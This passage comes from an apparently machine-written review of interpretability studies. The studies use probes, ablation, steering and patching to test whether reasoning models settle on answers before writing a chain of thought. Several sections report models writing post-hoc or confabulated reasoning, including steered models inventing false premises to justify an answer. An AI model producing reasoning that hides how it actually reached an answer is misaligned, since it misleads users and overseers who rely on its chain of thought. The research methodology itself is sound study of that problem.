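| Qwen3.5-4B, Logical Deduction | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) |

For Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, the gap is about 0.70. The activations contained the next name almost perfectly and the final answer hardly at all.

The probe picks the final answer slightly more often than chance, but this may not reflect the model's preference either. The final answer is never the next name at these positions, so a probe that detected the next name and guessed among the others would be right with probability 1/(K − 1), or 0.234 on average. The observed rate is slightly lower, at 0.221. For Llama, guessing this way would give 0.244, and the observed rate is 0.240.

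A probe might also miss a signal. To test this, Han and colleagues added the right candidate's vector to the activations at different strengths and retrained the probe. The probe found the right candidate 97.5 per cent of the time at full strength and 31.7 per cent at one tenth of full strength, so it could detect this kind of signal. The model might still represent its final answer in some other form that the probe can't read.

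The final answer became readable near the conclusion, but mostly just before the model wrote it. Accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before. It fell back to 0.389 two tokens after the answer appeared. A researcher who measured only the token before the answer could conclude that the model had settled on a decision when it was only preparing to write a word.

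These results don't show that ordinary answer probes detect only the next name, because Han and colleagues trained a separate probe for each target and chose a task where the final answer may not have existed yet. Llama did no better than chance when it had to answer DecisionDepth questions without reasoning.

### A case where the order reverses

Han and colleagues found the opposite on MMLU. They used Qwen3-8B with thinking enabled and, as in *Reasoning Theater*, attention probes that read the whole chain so far. They trained the probes on MMLU-Redux and tested them on 467 other MMLU questions, at every point in the reasoning where the next option letter differed from the final one. At the earlier of the two layers tested, the probe for the next letter beat its baseline by 23.0 percentage points, and the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8.

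The comparison isn't quite fair, because the final answer stays the same throughout a response while the next letter keeps changing. But several checks suggest that the final-answer probe had found more than the next word or the last one:

- Before the model had mentioned any option letter, the probe was already 40.2 points above its baseline.
- A rule that copied the most recently mentioned letter gained only 17.5 points.
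- On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8 per cent of the time and the correct answer 11.5 per cent of the time.

The last check tests whether the probe detects the true option or the option the model favours. Correct answers can't distinguish these, because the two options are the same. When the model answered incorrectly, the probe's output matched the model's answer rather than the true one.

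To find out why the order reversed, Han and colleagues tried to test Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B on both tasks with the same method. The probes for the next mention did not train reliably on DecisionDepth, so half of the comparison is missing. Han and colleagues say they cannot identify what reverses the order, because the model, task, positions and probe all changed together.

### Can the results be reconciled?

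The studies conflict less than they first appear to, because they measured different tasks with probes that had access to different amounts of text.

| Study and task | What the probe reads | Is the final answer readable early? |
|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues, MMLU | All tokens so far | Yes |
| Boppana and colleagues, GPQA-Diamond | All tokens so far | Weakly, then more and more |
| Han and colleagues, MMLU with Qwen3-8B | All tokens so far | Yes |
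| Xu and colleagues, MMLU and commonsense | One token | Roughly |
| *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, MMLU-Pro | One token | No |
| Xu and colleagues, Parity | One token | No |
| Han and colleagues, DecisionDepth | One token | No |

The task probably matters most, because a model can recall the answer to many MMLU questions as soon as it has read them, but it has to work out the answer to a Parity problem. Until it has done so, it should give each answer a probability of 50 per cent, and a good probe should not favour either one.

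Accuracy also depends on how many tokens the probe reads. On the same activations from DeepSeek-R1, reading all the tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 32 to 88 per cent. Han and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, using a probe that read only the last 64 tokens. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, its accuracy was 29.4 per cent, barely above a baseline of 26.7. Boppana and colleagues' probe, which read all the tokens, averaged 64.5 per cent over whole chains from a model of the same name. The two figures cover different stretches of the chain, so the comparison is only weak evidence that reading more tokens helps.

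A difference between models seems less likely to explain the reversal. Qwen3.5-4B had strongly favoured the next mention on DecisionDepth, but in an exploratory test on MMLU it favoured the final answer at one layer by almost the same margin as Qwen3-8B. Model size may still affect how early an answer can be read. Average probe accuracy on MMLU rose from 55 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to 73 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter version, presumably because larger models can answer more of the questions. Some of the probes for these smaller models trained poorly, which makes the trend less certain.

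### What a claim of early commitment needs

Before claiming that a model committed to an answer early, a researcher should train a second probe to predict which option the model will mention next, and report both probes' results at the same positions. Positions before the model has named any option are especially informative. The test should also include questions the model gets wrong, as Han and colleagues' check on Qwen3-8B did.

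The labels used to train probes also need care. Scalena and colleagues used labels from forced answers to train a probe that predicts whether a model has reached its final answer. They acknowledge that the probe may inherit the biases of that method, so its agreement with forced answers is not independent confirmation.

Shuffled labels can expose other shortcuts. Models often discuss options in order from A to D, which makes the next letter partly predictable from the order. In Han and colleagues' test with the 7-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on shuffled labels for the next option still scored 42.6 per cent, well above the expected one-third, so they didn't count that test as evidence.

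A probe that predicts whether reasoning will succeed can rely partly on an activation's position in the chain if success is more common at some positions than others. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this by comparing the probes with baselines whose labels are shuffled only among activations from the same position. The real probes beat these baselines by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

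Before concluding from a failed probe that an answer isn't in the activations, researchers should confirm that the probe trained properly and can find an artificial signal of realistic size. Han and colleagues follow this rule and don't treat their own failed probes as evidence that the activations lacked the next mention.

Finally, an answer read from activations has to be compared with the answer the model would give. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that in an arithmetic task, the answer a model favoured when asked directly changed substantially during the chain of thought and usually became stably correct only near the end. An early probe reading is evidence of commitment only if the model's output favours the same answer at that point and continues to favour it. The steadily confident responses in *Reasoning Theater*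 show this persistence as measured by the probe, and the answers the model gives on MMLU when forced to answer often match the probe's. To find out whether the model also relies on what the probe reads, researchers have to change the activations.

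## What does an early-settled answer mean for reading a chain of thought?

Models often settle on an answer and then go on writing. It is tempting to dismiss the later text as a performance, and the argument for doing so has three steps:

1. A chain of thought records how a model reached its answer only if the latent belief moves with the text.
2. If the belief settles first, the text that comes later did not produce it.
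3. The later text is therefore not a record of the decision.

Suppose a model favours Oslo after the first sentence of a twelve-sentence chain and still favours it at the end. According to this argument, a reader can learn nothing from the last eleven sentences about how the model arrived at Oslo.

An account of a decision can be accurate even if it is written afterward, which the opening premise leaves out. A judge may decide a case in the courtroom and write the opinion a week later, giving her real reasons. A model might likewise compare the cities in its activations and then write out the same comparison. Even if the belief changes as the text is written, the stated reasons may not be the real ones, because both the belief and the text could depend on something the text doesn't mention, such as a hint from the user. Timing can show whether the model could have reached its answer through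 the written reasoning, but not whether the reasons it gave are the real ones.

The second premise holds at the moment the belief settles, because later sentences can't affect earlier activations. But the model computes its final answer from the whole context, including the last eleven sentences. If one of them had exposed a mistake, the model might have switched to Prague. A belief that settles early can therefore still be open to change, and the sentences after it can be a useful check even if they leave the answer the same.

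Experiments can test whether an answer that settled early could still have changed. In Scalena and colleagues' study, altering numbers written after the answer had settled sometimes changed the final answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* describes a test that added "Wait, let me verify each step..." to finished chains, using 40 questions per benchmark. Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 10 to 62.5 per cent. But 10 per cent is well below chance, so many of the first chains had probably ended without a usable answer, and the gain is weak evidence that the model changed its mind. The stronger evidence is that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a set of logic puzzles fell from 87.5 to 65 per cent, so the extra check made it abandon correct answers.

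The remaining argument supports only a narrower conclusion, that text after the belief settles did not create the preference. That text may still be why the model kept it.

### How often do the belief and the text part?

The same paper tries to measure how common the gap is in nine open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven reasoning benchmarks. The researchers split each chain into steps and gave every step two yes-or-no labels. The first is whether the model has committed to the correct answer. They count the model as committed when the logit lens gives that answer a probability above 0.3. The second is whether the correct answer has appeared anywhere in the text so far. Their agreement score is the share of steps where the two labels match.

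Here is an invented chain of five steps:

| Step | Probability of the correct answer | Committed? | Answer in the text? | Labels match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0.60 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | 0.80 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | 0.81 | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agreement score is 2 out of 5, or 0.4. Across all models and benchmarks, the average was 61.9 per cent.

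The researchers then sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. A mismatched step counts as "confabulated" if the probability changed by less than 0.02 from the step before, as at step 4. This type made up 58.0 per cent of the 168,302 mismatches. The researchers interpret it as text that continues after the model has committed to an answer.

The definition requires the probability to be steady but not high, so it doesn't guarantee that interpretation. Suppose a chain states the correct answer at step 2, while the logit lens gives that answer a probability of 0.05 throughout. Every step from then on is a mismatch with a steady probability and so counts as confabulated, even though the lens never detected a commitment. Such cases may be common. According to an appendix, 85.4 per cent of the confabulated steps came from chains that did not meet the paper's criterion for early commitment,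 which is a lead of at least two steps over the text.

A closer look at 1,704 confabulated steps gives the researchers' view more support. The correct answer had an average probability of 0.85 in those steps, so the models had generally committed to an answer. The researchers also stress that the favoured answer never changed during these steps, but that was nearly guaranteed because they selected steps where the probability barely moved. The sample is also less than 2 per cent of the total.

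The agreement score is also flawed because both labels concern the correct answer rather than the one the model favours. A model that settles on a wrong answer at once and never mentions the right one gets a perfect score. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the score also fell from 0.895 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 0.193 for the 14-billion version, then rose to 0.897 for the 32-billion version. Differences in how the models format their answers seem a likelier cause than a reasoning habit that disappears and returns with size. The 61.9 per cent is therefore weak evidence about how often a model settles on an answer before its text shows it.

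### Removing a step, and removing the answer

The researchers also tested whether confabulated steps matter by cutting 2,088 chains at such a step and making the model answer. The model was right 7.8 percentage points more often than when they cut the same chains at random, and 2.8 points more often than when they cut one or two steps away. But they had chosen the confabulated step where the correct answer had the highest probability, so a forced answer would be expected to do well there. On the competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, cutting at the confabulated step was no better than cutting nearby.

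Another test kept the rest of the chain and replaced one step with a confabulated step from a different question. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points when the original step was itself confabulated and by about 2 points when it was not. This is better evidence that the confabulated steps did little. It also suggests that a model can usually do without any single step if it can still read the others.

To find out whether the commitment they had detected influences the answer, the researchers used ablation, which means removing something from the activations and seeing what changes. For each answer word there is a direction *d*, of length 1, that the model's output step uses to compute that word's score. They changed the activation vector *h* at the last token to

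h̃ = h − α(h · d)d,

where h · d is the amount of *h* that lies along *d*. After the change, the amount along *d* is (1 − α)(h · d). With α = 1 it is zero, so the answer's component is gone. The researchers also tried α = 3, 5 and 10, which do more than remove it. At α = 5, for example, the component becomes minus four times its original size, which pushes the model away from the word.

They reported the strength that changed the answer's probability most. The largest effect was on planning problems (ProsQA), where 11 of 20 answers from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model switched between right and wrong. On graduate-level science questions, no model switched more than 10 per cent of its answers.

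These switches don't show that the model had lost its preference, because the ablation may also have damaged its ability to write the preferred answer. The answers to the planning problems were invented words such as "impus". After a strong ablation, the model sometimes wrote normal sentences with "impu" in place of "impus", and sometimes repeated "ump" until it reached the length limit. Ablating a random direction at the same strength would have shown how much of the effect came from damage alone, but the paper reports no such comparison.

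### An answer that exists before the first word

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for the answer at the last token before the reasoning begins, which is the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, a statement fits a set of clues, an action is socially acceptable, or a sentence about sport is plausible.

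Their probe is simple. They averaged the activations from training questions that the model went on to answer yes, did the same for those it answered no, and subtracted:

w = μ_yes − μ_no.

A new question scores high if the model's activations on it point in the direction of *w*. The researchers measured the probe by its AUC, the chance that a random question answered yes scores higher than a random question answered no. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

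They also took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with either "..." or a version that GPT-5 had edited to imply the wrong answer. The table gives results for the two largest models. All figures except the AUC are percentages.

| Model and task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUC | Answers changed by "..." | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
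|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, anachronisms | 87.4 | 87.8 | 0.999 | 2 | 70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, logic | 65.4 | 89.6 | 0.878 | 20 | 38 |
| Gemma 2 9B, social | 89.8 | 88.6 | 0.996 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B, sport | 77.8 | 89.0 | 0.956 | 52 | 54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, anachronisms | 75.2 | 87.0 | 1.000 | 6 | 78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, logic | 78.4 | 88.6 | 0.778 | 10 | 36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, social | 87.0 | 86.4 | 0.998 | 0 | 14 |
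| Qwen 2.5 7B, sport | 79.6 | 87.0 | 0.961 | 10 | 42 |

The anachronism results for Gemma clearly show a belief that settled early but could still change. Reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy, and the probe could predict nearly every answer in advance. Removing the reasoning changed 2 per cent of answers, but wrong reasoning changed 70 per cent. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "formed before the CoT but held defeasibly". The model might rarely write such reasoning itself, but if it did, its answer would often change to match.

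An answer can be predictable in advance and still depend on the reasoning. On sport questions, the probe predicted Gemma's answers with an AUC of 0.956, but removing the reasoning changed more than half of them. The probe may detect some feature of the question that usually leads the reasoning to one conclusion.

The removal test has the same weakness as other tests that force an answer, because the model may work out the answer only when it has to give one.

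### Steering towards the other answer

To test whether the models used the information the probe reads, Cox and colleagues tried to change the models' answers by steering. At every token the model wrote, they added a multiple of *w* to its activations, pushing towards yes if the model had correctly answered no, and towards no if it had correctly answered yes. For comparison, they also steered with random vectors of the same length at right angles to *w*.

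Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso report in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, a conference abstract of the same work, that steering flipped over 50 per cent of answers. That figure means little by itself, because a model so damaged that it can only guess will flip half its answers to yes-or-no questions, and steering in random directions did level off at about 50 per cent. The evidence is that steering with *w* always flipped more answers than steering in random directions at the same strength. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, which random directions disturbed less.

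Cox and colleagues emphasise two ways the text failed when steering produced a wrong answer. In confabulation, the model invents a premise that supports the answer. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and so accepted an implausible sentence about him. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Another model was told that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall. It repeated this correctly, then judged it implausible that limes were the cheapest.

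A third kind of failure was more common than either. GPT-5 mini judged whether each text contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed. In a random sample of 200 texts, the counts were:

| | The conclusion follows | The conclusion doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | 5 | 40 |
| At least one premise false | 47 | 108 |

More than half the texts had a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow even from that premise. Cox and colleagues call this hallucination and found more of it at higher steering strengths, so part of it is probably damage from the steering. The judge was also not fully reliable, since it gave the same label to only 81.5 per cent of the texts when asked again.

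The steering itself may have caused the two failures. It continued while the model wrote its verdict, so a push towards "no" at that point could produce the reply about limes even if the model had made no early decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest switching off the steering before the final answer. But the steering could still cause the invented premises. The direction *w* seems to represent general ideas such as "impossible" rather than a particular answer, and a constant push towards "plausible" could make a model write that Messi plays basketball. The model would then base its answer on that text in the usual way.

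Steering only at the last token before the reasoning would be more informative. If the answer still flipped, the early state must have influenced it, although the influence might pass through what the model wrote. The current experiment shows that a model can write a fluent case for an answer that researchers steer it towards, but not how often a model does this without steering.

Steering is still worth doing because its results can conflict with a probe's. The researchers also tested GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. For anachronisms, the probe's AUC was above 0.9, but steering flipped hardly more answers than random directions did. The probe alone would have suggested an early decision. Either this model relies more on what it writes, as Cox and colleagues suspect, or the steering method was too crude for it.

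### Right answers from failed chains

Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) used patching on 1,319 arithmetic word problems in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They saved a model's activations as it reasoned step by step through each problem, then asked the same question again with an instruction to give only the answer. They replaced the activation vector at the end of this second prompt with one saved from the reasoning and let the model continue.

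Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6 per cent of the problems with reasoning and 8.7 per cent without. At least one patch led to the correct answer on 99.5 per cent of the problems (all but six), including nearly all of those where the original reasoning had failed. For Qwen 2.5 7B, at least one patch worked on 99.7 per cent of the problems.

The figure counts the best of many attempts, which weakens the apparent evidence that a model can have the right answer in its activations while it writes a wrong one. The researchers tried every token of the reasoning at about half the layers, so a chain of 180 tokens allows some 2,900 patches of a 32-layer model. If each patch had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 94 per cent of the time. Typical patches had a success rate far above 0.1 per cent, but picking out a successful one still requires knowing the correct answer.

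The content of the patches matters. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced successful ones with random vectors of the same size, only 20.7 per cent still led to the correct answer. But the patches often don't contain a finished answer. When a patch made Llama write out full reasoning, the model was right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10.8 per cent when it gave only an answer, which was barely more often than without a patch. Activations from the first quarter of the reasoning also worked better than those from the last quarter (33.6 against 22.0 per cent), whereas one would expect the opposite if the answer built up as the text grew. Many patches seem to have restarted the reasoning, which then went better than the first time.

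A follow-up on 25 tasks, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, combined the patches. For each question, the researchers averaged the activations that led to the correct answer and subtracted half the average of those that didn't. They then rotated the model's activations at the end of the prompt to point in that direction. Llama's accuracy without step-by-step instructions rose from 46 to 85 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for ordinary reasoning. It wrote an average of 19 tokens per question. But sorting the activations requires the correct answer, so the direction may partly encode that answer. When the researchers averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46 per cent.

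Both experiments show that some of a model's activations, in a different context and with the right choice of patch, were enough to lead the model to the right answer. This doesn't establish that the model privately favoured that answer during the failed chain.

### Sums that the model does as it writes

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, found a case where models work out the answer as they write the chain of thought. They gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", and the models wrote first that B is 5 and then that A is 6. The researchers trained separate probes for every token position and layer to read each variable's value.

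Before the reasoning began, the best probe could read the value of A, one of ten possible digits, from Qwen2.5-7B in only 17.9 per cent of cases. During the reasoning, its accuracy was at least 97 per cent. In eight other models, accuracy was at most 26 per cent before the reasoning and at least 93 per cent during it. The models could often work out B a little earlier, but they didn't have the final answer.

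Kudo and colleagues then intervened on the model's activations after the reasoning was complete. Changing the activations over the reasoning, especially its last steps, could alter the final answer, but changing those over the original problem could not. At least for these problems, this rules out a model that solves the problem while reading it and then writes out reasoning that has no effect on its answer.

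The result is cleaner than one could expect from ordinary use, because each prompt contained three worked examples that fixed the format and left the models little opportunity to write anything but the necessary steps. Still, the result shows that the argument from early settling does not hold in general, since on these problems the models had no early answer that the written steps could have concealed.

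### Reading easy and hard questions

When a model can answer a question without reasoning, its answer may not have come from the steps it writes, and a phrase like "let me consider each option" does not show that it was still undecided. Readers can still check whether the steps are sound, because a valid argument supports its conclusion no matter when the model reached it. False steps matter even if the model favoured the right answer from the start, because wrong reasoning can lead it to change that answer.

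On a hard question that the model gets wrong without reasoning, some of the text must have contributed to a correct answer, unless the model was lucky. The reader still can't tell which part. Two lines of a long chain may have determined the answer, and the reasoning may have depended on something the model never wrote down.

Difficulty depends on the model and the individual question, so a benchmark's name is a poor guide to it. Gemma 2 9B scored 65.4 per cent on the logic questions without reasoning. If it could answer some questions and guessed on the rest, with half of those guesses right, then about 31 per cent of the questions were easy for it and the others were hard.

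Someone with access to the model can often find out whether it needed its reasoning by asking the same question several times with reasoning turned off. If the answers vary or are wrong, the reasoning probably contributed to the original answer. If they all match the original answer, the model didn't need the reasoning, but its answer may still have changed if the reasoning had supported a different one.
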